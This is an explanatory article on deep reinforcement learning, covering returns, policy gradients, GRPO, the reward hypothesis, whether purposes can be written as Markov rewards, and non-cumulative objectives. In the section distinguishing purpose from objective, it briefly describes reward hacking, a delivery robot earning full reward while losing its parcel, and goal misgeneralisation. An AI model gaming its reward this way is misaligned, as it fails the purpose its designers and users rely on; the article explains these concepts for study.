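# Training signals beyond cumulative reward in deep reinforcement learning, and how they shape what an agent pursues

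## Rewards, returns and the other signals that train an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a board game, a robot's surroundings or a conversation with a user. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the step. Nobody shows the agent the right action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi this way, and AI companies now train large language models with related methods.

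In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise the sum of its rewards over time. In practice, the task's reward is often only one of the signals that train the network. Designers add bonuses for novelty, train the network to predict the next camera image, subtract penalties for diverging from an earlier version of the agent, or replace the sum of rewards with another quantity. Any of these can change what the trained agent does, sometimes in unintended ways.

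### States, actions and returns

Most of the theory uses a model called the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

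Suppose a delivery robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor, and the door is cell 10. At each step the robot can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay put, and a wall behind cell 0 blocks any move further left. Entering the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other step gives a reward of 0, and there is no time limit. A screen in cell 0 shows random pictures, but looking at it gives no reward.

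What the robot should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is 0.99 in the corridor. Walking straight to the door takes ten steps. The first nine give a reward of 0 and the tenth gives 1, so the return from cell 0 is $0.99^9$, about 0.914. A robot that spends 100 steps in front of the screen before walking straight to the door gets a return of $0.99^{109}$, about 0.334.

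The discount helps determine which policy is best. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a grid of three cells between two exits, one of which pays 1. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent has a reason to prefer a direction only in the cell next to the paying exit. With $\gamma = 1$, both directions from the middle cell are worth 1, because the agent can always turn round and reach the exit later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy takes the shortest path. In the corridor, too, if $\gamma = 1$, a robot that takes a week to reach the door does as well as one that walks straight there. Murphy concludes that the discount is a design decision, like the reward function, and has to reflect the behaviour the designer wants. Some designers instead use a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, or the average reward per step.

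Many algorithms also estimate a value function, $V(s)$, the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. For a robot that walks straight, the value is 1 in cell 9, 0.99 in cell 8 and 0.914 in cell 0. Each value equals the next reward plus 0.99 times the value of the next cell. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an agent learn from a single step. The agent compares its estimate for the state it left with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state. It uses the difference, called the temporal-difference error, to correct the first estimate without waiting for the episode to end.

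### How a reward changes a network

A reward is just a number, and a network does not improve by receiving one. Something has to turn the number into a change of weights. Policy-gradient methods do this directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, lets the agent finish an episode and then applies the following update for each step it took:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

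Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\alpha$ for the step size. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the action just taken more likely in that state. The return $G_t$ scales how far the weights move in that direction.

Suppose the untrained robot gives each of its three moves in cell 0 a probability of one third, then happens to walk straight to the door, for a return of 0.914 from its first step. If the network keeps one adjustable preference per move and $\alpha$ is 1, the update from that step raises the probability of moving right in cell 0 from 0.33 to about 0.55. The reward only scaled this change and was not an input to the network. Whether an agent trained this way comes to pursue reward itself is therefore a separate question, to be tested by experiments on the trained agent.

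The plain rule is noisy. A robot that began by staying at the screen still earned 0.334, so the update makes staying more likely too, only by less. Over many episodes the policy comes to favor actions with larger returns, but slowly. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return, typically the estimated value of the state. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the outcome was than expected. If the robot's estimate for cell 0 is 0.6, the straight walk has an advantage of about +0.31 and the screen-watching run one of about −0.27, so the update from the screen-watching run now makes staying less likely. As *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes, subtracting the baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its average.

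A baseline cannot help before the first success. Until the robot first enters the door, every reward is zero, so there is nothing to reinforce. In this corridor, a robot moving at random reaches the door after only 165 steps on average, but in a large building it might never get there. Murphy describes this problem, called sparse reward, as one that remains even when the reward function is correct. It is the main reason designers add extra signals.

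In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward often comes once, after the whole answer. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes how REINFORCE credits that one reward equally to every token. GRPO, a popular method for training models to reason, keeps the equal credit but samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one relative to the group, usually by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, every token in a right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, even in a muddled sentence, and every token in a wrong answer gets about −0.58.

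### Two claims about reward

Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. This is now known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) trace this wording to 2004 and make it precise. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The hypothesis then means that, for any such goal, there is a reward and discount that rank policies in the same order as the goal does. Such a reward and discount exist only if the ranking meets certain conditions.

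Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, hypothesise that intelligence and abilities such as perception, language and social skill can be understood as serving to maximise reward in a rich environment. In one of their examples, an agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it would have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a pebble-collecting company. They also conjecture that a sufficiently powerful agent learning by trial and error in such an environment would in practice become generally intelligent.

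Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing their hypothesis with Sutton's. Sutton's is about which goals a reward can express, while theirs is about which abilities an agent gains from pursuing almost any of those goals. They also allow agents to learn from signals other than reward, and they expect effective agents to use such signals, including value estimates and predictions of future observations, to earn more reward.

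In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) repeat the argument that one well-optimised signal may be enough for broad capability. They concede that this does not obviously produce an AI that users can steer. They sketch a solution in which the user sets the goal and the system adjusts the reward to serve it. For example, if a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network could turn heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the user's later feedback could correct that reward.

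### Purpose, objective, training signal and learned goal

In the fitness example, what the user wants differs from what the agent maximises. There are two more things to distinguish from these, and much confusion in discussions of what an agent "wants" comes from using one word for all four.

| Term | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the designer wants the agent to bring about, written down or not | Parcels arrive in the room behind the door |
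| Objective | The formal quantity that the designer sets training to maximise | The expected discounted return, at best 0.914 from cell 0 |
| Training signal | Any number or error that changes the network during training | The advantage in each update; the error in the value estimate |
| Learned goal | What the trained agent steers towards, judging by its behaviour in situations unlike its training | Perhaps the door, perhaps the right-hand end of any corridor |

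If the robot drops its parcel and arrives empty-handed, it still earns its 0.914, because the reward doesn't depend on the parcel. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the specified reward but fails the purpose behind it. The literature has long treated the designer and the agent as separate parties. Bowling and colleagues analyse the case where a designer outside the agent holds the preferences, and Silver and colleagues allow the agent's internal reward to differ from the design goal as long as it serves that goal.

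An agent's training signal can differ from its objective. If one network produces both the policy and the value estimate, correcting errors in the value estimate also changes the weights that determine the robot's actions. The designer uses these errors to train the robot, but the return doesn't include them, so accurate value estimates are not part of the robot's objective.

The learned goal is the hardest of the four to identify. In every training episode the door is at the right-hand end, so "go to the door" and "go right" produce the same steps and returns, and the reward cannot favour either goal. Only a corridor with the door on the left would distinguish them. If an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in that corridor, it shows goal misgeneralisation.

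### Where a signal can enter training

Most of the signals that designers add fit somewhere in one expression, which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t + \beta\, b_t)\Big] \;-\; c\,L_{\text{aux}} \;-\; \lambda\, D(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The task reward $r_t$ is the extrinsic reward. The designer chooses the weights $\beta$, $c$ and $\lambda$. When all three are zero, the expression is the ordinary expected return.

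The most drastic option is to change the objective. A designer might maximise the average return over the worst tenth of episodes instead of over all episodes, or drop the reward $r_t$ and let the agent explore without a task.

A milder option is to keep the sum but add a term $b_t$ to the reward. This term might reward the robot for progress towards the door (a shaping reward) or for something computed from its own experience (an intrinsic reward). Murphy describes one intrinsic reward, an exploration bonus that is large when the agent has seldom tried an action in the current state. The added term counts towards the return, so the agent will give up other reward to get it. A bonus that the robot can collect only in cell 0 therefore competes with the reward for reaching the door.

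An auxiliary loss, $L_{\text{aux}}$, is a prediction error that trains the network but never enters the reward. The robot's network might predict the next camera image, for example, and the error then adjusts the same layers that the policy uses. *MERL* (2019) lists UNREAL, a 2016 system that trained an agent to predict rewards alongside its main task, among earlier examples. *MERL* itself adds a measure of how well the agent's value estimates match the returns it later gets. The update treats the states the robot visited as fixed and only improves the predictions made there, so the robot gets no reward for going somewhere predictable. The policy with the highest return stays the same, though the network may find it sooner or settle on a different policy.

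The last term is a penalty. In language-model training, $D$ is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is often the model before reinforcement learning. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) writes the common recipe as a policy-gradient objective minus a weighted sum of these divergences over all steps. Such a penalty changes which policy is best, because a high-scoring policy far from the reference can lose to a lower-scoring one nearby. A separate technique limits the size of each update. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, weakens the gradient once the policy has moved past a threshold. This keeps any single update from moving the policy far, as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* describes, but the policy can still move any distance over many updates.

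The same measurement can be used in more than one of these places, with opposite effects. Suppose the robot's network tries to predict the next picture on the screen and keeps failing because the pictures are random. If the prediction error is used as an auxiliary loss, the network wastes training on something it cannot learn, but the robot has no reason to stay and watch. Using the error as a bonus for surprise adds it to the robot's reward, which gives the robot a reason to stay in cell 0.

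## Checking whether a purpose can be written as cumulative reward

Some purposes cannot be expressed by any reward function. Bowling and colleagues identified five conditions that determine whether a purpose can be expressed with a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step. A designer can check these conditions before writing any reward.

### Five conditions on a ranking

The designer starts with comparisons instead of numbers. Because the world is partly random, a policy leads to a gamble over histories, so the designer has to compare gambles. The notation $A \succsim B$ means that gamble $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that they are equally good. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

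| Condition | What has to hold | A purpose that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any $A$ and $B$, the designer prefers one or holds them equally good | Serve justice and mercy, with no view on how they compare |
| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ | Prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$ |
| Independence | $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for every $C$ and every $p$ between 0 and 1 | Gather the most food with expected risk at most 0.10 |
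| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some $p$ makes $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ | Accept no added chance of a death, whatever the gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step $t$ in front of $A$ and $B$ multiplies the gap between them by a fixed $\gamma(t)$, from 0 to 1 | Lock exactly one of two doors |

The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms from the theory of rational choice. If a ranking meets them, there is a utility function $u$ that gives each history a number such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Conversely, any ranking by expected utility meets all four.

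A designer can convert a utility, which scores a whole history, into per-step rewards by setting each reward to the change in utility at that step, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by step $t$. These rewards add up to the utility of the full history. But each reward may depend on everything that happened before, so the agent or its trainer would need a complete memory.

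The fifth condition removes that dependence. Bowling and colleagues state it as indifference between two gambles:

$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A, \qquad \text{where } q = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}$$

With $\gamma(t) = 1$ this describes a fair coin. One of two histories will happen, step $t$ will come before one of them, and the designer doesn't mind which one it delays. To see what follows in general, let $B$ be the empty history, give it utility 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of step $t$ alone. Taking expected utilities on both sides and dividing by $q$ leaves the following, because $(1-q)/q$ equals $\gamma(t)$:

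$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

So the utility of a history is a reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this repeatedly gives the return. Conversely, if utility has this form, then $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ equals $r(t)$ for every $A$. The difference is therefore the same for $A$ and $B$, and rearranging that equality gives back the indifference. So the five conditions are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward.

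The discount in this theorem can vary from step to step. A constant below 1 is ordinary discounting, a value of 1 throughout gives a plain sum of rewards, and a 0 marks the end of an episode. The designer's ranking determines which of these applies. With a single constant discount, the designer can express fewer purposes than the theorem allows.

### Finding a reward, or learning that none exists

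Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked a more concrete question. Given a known, finite environment with a known discount, is there a Markov reward for a particular task? They considered three ways to state a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable;
- a partial ordering of policies, where the designer might name a few great ones and a few to avoid, and leave the rest unranked;
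- a partial ordering of trajectories (state–action sequences of a fixed length), such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least a subgoal within twenty".

A reward expresses the task if the returns from the start state match the designer's comparisons. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no reward can express.

Their main counterexample needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a night-watch robot passes door 1 and then door 2, and at each door it can lock it (L) or leave it open (O). The designer wants exactly one door locked, so LO and OL are acceptable, and LL and OO are not. The state records only which door the robot is at. Any Markov reward then consists of four numbers, one for each action at each door, and the returns satisfy

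$$G_{LO} + G_{OL} = r_1(L) + r_1(O) + \gamma\,[\,r_2(L) + r_2(O)\,] = G_{LL} + G_{OO}$$

For both acceptable policies to score higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no reward works. The same problem arises in a grid when the task is to keep moving in one direction, whichever it is.

Bowling and colleagues traced the failure to an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference in value between them but can't reverse which one is better. The robot's goal violates this because locking door 2 is better than leaving it open if the robot left door 1 open, but worse if it locked door 1.

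If the designer instead wants at least one door locked, a reward of 1 per lock ranks LL, LO and OL above OO. But if the three acceptable policies must also tie, the equation above means that OO must tie with them. Abel and colleagues treat these as two separate standards, and this task meets only the looser one.

They also gave an algorithm for each kind of task. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

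1. For each policy, compute how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies times the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards.
2. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Require the acceptable policies to tie and to beat every fringe policy by at least a margin $\epsilon$.
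4. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, to find the rewards with the largest $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that none exist.

Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. Any such path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must cross the fringe, so no unacceptable policy can be better than every fringe policy. For the two doors, the largest possible $\epsilon$ is 0, and the algorithm reports failure. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but only if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues proved that a version of the problem with a finite set of reward values is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

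To see how common failures are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Failures are therefore not confined to contrived cases, but these results are weak evidence of how often a real purpose fails, since a random set of policies may not reflect any purpose.

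In a second experiment, an agent learned in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. The designer accepted only two very cautious policies. Near the fire, both chose a safe sideways move and relied on slips to make progress. With the reward from the algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because that reward defines a different task.

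A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same two states and two actions. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2, which leads the agent to stay in state 1 in the first environment and state 2 in the second. The designer would have to reward a different state in each, so no reward that depends only on the state works in both. They conclude that the designer has to know which environment the agent will face. But this conclusion depends on defining the task by the actions the agent takes. A designer who wanted the agent to end up in state 1 could use the same reward in both environments and let the agent work out the actions.

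### Failures that more memory can repair

The two-door task can be written as cumulative reward if the state also records whether door 1 is locked. The designer can then give a reward of 1 at door 2 for whichever action leaves exactly one door locked. Bowling and colleagues point to follow-up work by Abel and others that resolves this type of counterexample by constructing a larger state.

Abel and colleagues anticipated the objection that their results depend on the Markov restriction. They replied that they take the environment and its states as given, and that learning from rewards based on full histories becomes impractical as histories grow. With a hundred doors, each either locked or left open, there are $2^{100}$ possible histories. But checking that exactly one door is locked requires a memory with only three values: none locked so far, one, or more than one. In practice, a designer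 therefore has to work out how much of the past the purpose depends on, and a small summary is often enough.

An agent also needs memory to act on some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Suppose the two chances are equal and the designer values the average total minus a weight times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, which is better once the weight exceeds 2. An agent that has forgotten the first number can't do this. If the state includes that number, a Markov reward can make this behaviour optimal.

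A rule for a language model such as "mention exactly one of these two drugs" has the same structure as the two-door counterexample. But the model's state includes the text it has written so far, so a reward for the finished answer can express the rule without extra memory. The problem can still arise if the purpose depends on earlier conversations that the model cannot see.

These results concern whether a suitable reward exists, not whether the designer will find it or whether an agent can learn from it. For example, the designer of the corridor robot that arrives without its parcel could have rewarded entering the door with the parcel, but wrote a different reward.

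### Failures that memory cannot repair

For independence, however, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a survival budget. Suppose the purpose is "most food, with expected risk at most 0.10", and any option within the limit beats any option outside it.

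| Option | Expected food | Expected risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.15 | No |
| B | 5 | 0.05 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 5 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 2.5 | 0.05 | Yes |

B is preferred to A because A breaks the limit. Mixing each of them half and half with C reverses the preference, because the A mixture is within the limit and yields 5, while the B mixture yields 2.5. This violates independence, which requires the B mixture to remain preferred.

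Penalizing risk does not solve this. The best mixture of A, B and C is half A and half B, with food 7.5 and risk 0.10. Suppose the designer rewards food minus $\lambda$ times risk. Always choosing A scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 50, and always choosing B scores highest when it is above 50. At exactly 50, A, B and every mixture of the two score 2.5, even though always choosing A is forbidden. A mixture's expected return is the weighted average of the returns of its parts, so it can never exceed the best of them, even if the reward depends on the entire history.

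Arguably, the purpose itself is at fault here. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the animal gets C or chooses between A and B. Before the toss, the plan "choose A if I get the choice" is within the limit, because the chance of getting the safe C brings the average risk down to 0.10. After the toss, A alone has risk 0.15 and breaks the limit, so the animal should switch to B. Its best action depends on something that could have happened but didn't, which Bowling and colleagues find harder to defend than a simple breach of independence. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the limit is for. A company with a thousand robots may care about the fleet's average accident rate, in which case it makes sense to count the other robots' outcomes. If the limit is meant to protect the individual who faces A, the designer should restate it as a limit on each choice.

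Continuity fails when one outcome is so bad that no gain can make up for any added chance of it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) call this condition "Safety First" in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. If there are two safe outcomes, one better than the other, a gamble between the better one and the disaster is worse than the lesser safe outcome when the disaster has any chance of happening, and better when it has none. No probability makes the two options equally good, so no utility function with single numbers can represent the ranking.

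A 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner covers rankings that keep completeness, transitivity and independence but drop continuity. Their utilities are lists of numbers compared lexicographically, which means the second entry matters only when the first entries tie. Two entries are enough for Safety First. In an example by Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent passes up a high reward when the route to it is less safe, but takes the larger reward when both routes carry the same risk. The researchers extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of steps, using a vector of rewards instead of a single number, and show that optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards. This is not true when the designer limits expected risk instead, as in the food example.

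A scalar reward may still be enough in this case. Suppose a robot's options differ in expected reward by at most 10, and any two that differ in their chance of disaster differ by at least 0.001. A penalty above 10,000 for a disaster then ranks all of them correctly. No penalty is large enough for every possible gamble, because the difference in risk can be arbitrarily small. A designer can therefore use a scalar reward to pick the right policy from a known, finite list, even though it cannot reproduce the whole ranking. Even that is impossible in the food example, because no scalar reward makes the best mixture the only best policy.

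### Is a single number enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They preferred one general method to specialized methods for handling multiple objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single number is a special case of a list of numbers, so a method that handles lists is more general.

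Their main technical argument is that a weighted sum of objectives can't always select the policy a designer wants. Suppose a delivery robot has three policies. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for quietness, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced one scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4 overall and one of the other two always scores at least 5, so the balanced policy never scores highest.

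But a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the designer wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible on each delivery, the reward can be that lower score, given at the end. The balanced policy then gets 4 and the others get 0. This requires a record of both scores, but the reward is still one number. Suppose the designer instead wants to maximize the lower of the two average scores over many deliveries. Alternating between the extremes then gives averages of 5 and 5, although each extreme alone is worth 0. This purpose violates independence, so no scalar reward can express it.

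Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right about lexicographic purposes and some trade-offs between averages, but having several objectives is not enough to make their case. Hamidi and Deacon, who are sympathetic to it, concede that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and that if the weights depend on circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. In their view, the drives that are hard to capture with a scalar reward are those that work as a minimum to satisfy instead of a quantity to maximise.

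Vamplew and colleagues also argue for keeping objectives separate even when a single number would express today's purpose perfectly, and the theorems don't affect this argument. An agent that receives its rewards as separate numbers can learn about other trade-offs while it follows the current one, and can switch quickly when priorities change. The total alone doesn't show what each part contributed.

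A more philosophical objection to completeness is that some values have no common measure. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take up this argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They ask how one would put a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Being indifferent between them is compatible with completeness, but having no ranking is not. If someone is indifferent, slightly improving the breakfast should make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they probably have no ranking. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask designers to notice what they assume when they write a reward and to consider other ways of describing goals, without asking the field to give up reward.

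Hamidi and Deacon take the objection further. They argue that evolution produces organisms in separate niches that nobody can rank against each other, so the process has no complete ordering for a reward to represent. That may be true of evolution, but the argument is weaker when applied to someone training an agent, who usually has a purpose in mind. They say they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

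A purpose can still have a usable reward even if it leaves some policies unranked. Abel and colleagues studied such partial orderings in 2021, and their algorithm looks for any reward that respects the comparisons the designer did make. This reward will also rank the policies the designer left unranked, and the trained agent will act on those rankings. People may then mistake an arbitrary tradeoff between, say, honesty and kindness for part of the purpose.

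### Comparing the alternatives

If a purpose fails the test, the designer can look for another way to specify it. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. They derived exact conditions for when a scalar Markov reward can express a task in each of these families, and found that in each family it cannot express most tasks.

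Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One ranks above another if, in every environment, it can express every ordering of policies that the other can. They used orderings rather than single best policies because training often stops short of the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

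Markov rewards sit low in the resulting diagram. Reward machines, which add a finite memory to the reward, can express everything Markov rewards can and more. Above that level there is no simple ladder. Subramani and colleagues proved that each of the following five can express a task that the other four cannot:

- **Reward machines** can track a summary of the past. A tiny change in a policy can only ever change its score by a tiny amount.
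- **Linear temporal logic** uses formulas such as "eventually reach the door and never enter the laboratory", which are true or false of a run. With only two possible scores for a run, it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment.
- **Limit average reward** scores the long-run average per step, so it ignores differences that occur only early in a run.
- **Regularised objectives** add a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, such as a bonus for acting randomly.
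- **Outer nonlinear rewards** apply a function to the expected return. They can express "succeed with probability at least 0.5" without valuing anything above 0.5.

It makes a large difference whether the function is applied to the return of each run or to the expected return. In the two-door example, suppose rewards are scaled so that each lock adds 1 to the return, and the function gives 1 if its input is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. Applied to the return of each run, it rewards locking exactly one door, as intended. Applied to the expected return, it also gives 1 to a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to lock each door, although that robot locks exactly one door only half the time.

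Subramani and colleagues showed that applying a function to each run's return is as expressive as assigning utilities directly to whole runs. The designer can choose rewards that give every run a different return, so the return identifies the run and the function can map it to that run's utility. They acknowledge that such results depend on allowing arbitrary functions and may matter less in practice. Their diagram also assumes a constant discount and policies that depend only on the current state, so parts of it could change for agents with memory.

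A designer has to consider both what an objective can express and how easy it is to work with. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) separate these questions using a distinction from linguistics. They treat a reward function as syntax and the ranking of policies it produces as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. Specifications with the same meaning can still differ in how easily a designer can combine them or an algorithm can optimise them. Markov rewards express less than many alternatives, but they fit the standard methods, which compute long-run values from one-step relations like the Bellman equation.

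The dispute over scalar reward has been hard to settle partly because Silver and colleagues were defending a general method of learning, while their critics were mostly pointing to purposes that scalar reward cannot express. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general, though they did not study this trade-off directly. They also note that many methods for learning a reward from human feedback train a model to score each step, which assumes a Markov reward before anyone gives feedback.

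## Choosing an objective other than a sum of rewards

If a sum of rewards doesn't fit the purpose, a designer can keep the rewards and change how training combines them. Suppose an agent can produce one of three reward sequences, with no discounting:

| Sequence | Sum | Maximum | Minimum | Mean divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 3, 3) | 10 | 4 | **3** | **7.07** |
| B (0, 0, 9) | 9 | **9** | 0 | 0.71 |
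| C (6, 6, 0) | **12** | 6 | 0 | 1.41 |

Which sequence is best depends on what the rewards measure. If they count parcels delivered each day, the sum matters, and C is best. If they measure the potency of three candidate drugs and a company will develop just one, only the maximum matters, and B is best. If they are the speeds of three links in a network, the slowest link limits the whole connection, so A is best. A also scores highest on the last measure, the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh gains against how much they fluctuate.

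### Paying the agent for changes in the score

In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) turn such objectives back into ordinary sums by rewarding the agent at each step with the change in its score so far, just as a designer can convert a utility into rewards. The state then needs to include only a summary of past rewards, not the whole history. For the maximum, the summary is the best reward so far, and the agent receives a nonzero reward only when it beats that record. C then becomes (6, 0, 0), while B stays (0, 0, 9). For the minimum, the summary is the lowest reward so far, and A becomes (4, −1, 0), which adds up to 3. The Sharpe ratio needs three numbers: the count, the mean and the mean square. Standard algorithms then work without changes and keep their convergence guarantees.

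The agent also needs the summary to choose well. Suppose the objective is the expected value of the lower of two rewards. The first is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a 1, the gamble is better, because the expected minimum is 0.7 instead of 0. After a −1, the certain 0 is better, because the gamble can only lower the minimum. An agent that remembers the first reward averages −0.15. Nägele and colleagues found that an earlier method, which ignores the first reward, always takes the certain 0 and averages −0.5.

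They then tested the conversion on practical problems. In a simulated moon landing with random wind, they penalised the lander's top speed. The resulting agents consistently found a better trade-off between speed and the other landing rewards than agents penalised at every step for squared speed.

The method also helped in some search problems, where an agent repeatedly modifies an object to improve it by some measure. If the reward at each step is the improvement made, the sum depends only on the final version. The agent then has to learn when to stop, and it loses reward for every temporary setback. Rewarding the best version found removes both problems. In a task that gave agents 20 steps to simplify a graph representing a quantum process, agents trained on the sum needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance as those trained on the best version. Nägele and colleagues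 also compared average performance during training on two kinds of quantum error-correction problem. The best-version objective did 3% to 62% better on five tasks that involved preparing quantum states, but made almost no difference on five that involved discovering codes. When episodes lasted many hundreds of steps, learning started slowly, perhaps because the agent seldom improved on its best version and so earned almost no reward.

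The test on the Sharpe ratio was less encouraging. Agents divided money among 11 US stock-sector indices, using data from 2006 to 2021. Training on the exact ratio gave a score of 13.33 in the training years, against 10.51 for a common step-by-step approximation. This advantage disappeared in later test years, when the two scored 0.51 and 0.53, because both had overfitted to training data that didn't represent those years.

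Optimizing the Sharpe ratio of an endless process requires a different method, because there is no finished run to score. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) solves a series of simpler problems, each of which combines mean and variance with a fixed weight, and after each one resets the weight to the ratio just achieved. The ratio rises each round and converges to the best possible value.

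### Learning from the best moment

An older method for maximizing the largest reward changed the Bellman equation so that a state's value was the larger of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows how this fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the first reward is always 6. The second reward is 12 or 0 under one policy and 9 or 7 under another, with equal probability in each case. The expected maximum is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second. But the modified equation averages the second reward before comparing it with the 6, so it gives the first policy a value of 6 and the second a value of 8, and ranks the worse policy higher. Adding the best reward so far to the state solves the problem.

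Veviurko and colleagues tested this in mazes where an agent steers a ball to a goal. In one set of tests, only every $k$th cell on the way gave a reward, with larger rewards nearer the goal. Max-reward versions of PPO and of TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, learned to reach the goal for every $k$ from 1 to 4. The standard versions tended to converge to worse policies when $k$ was large. Staying in a rewarding cell keeps increasing the sum of rewards but not the maximum. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push or slide a puck to a target. Standard TD3 failed at both tasks, but the max-reward version learned both.

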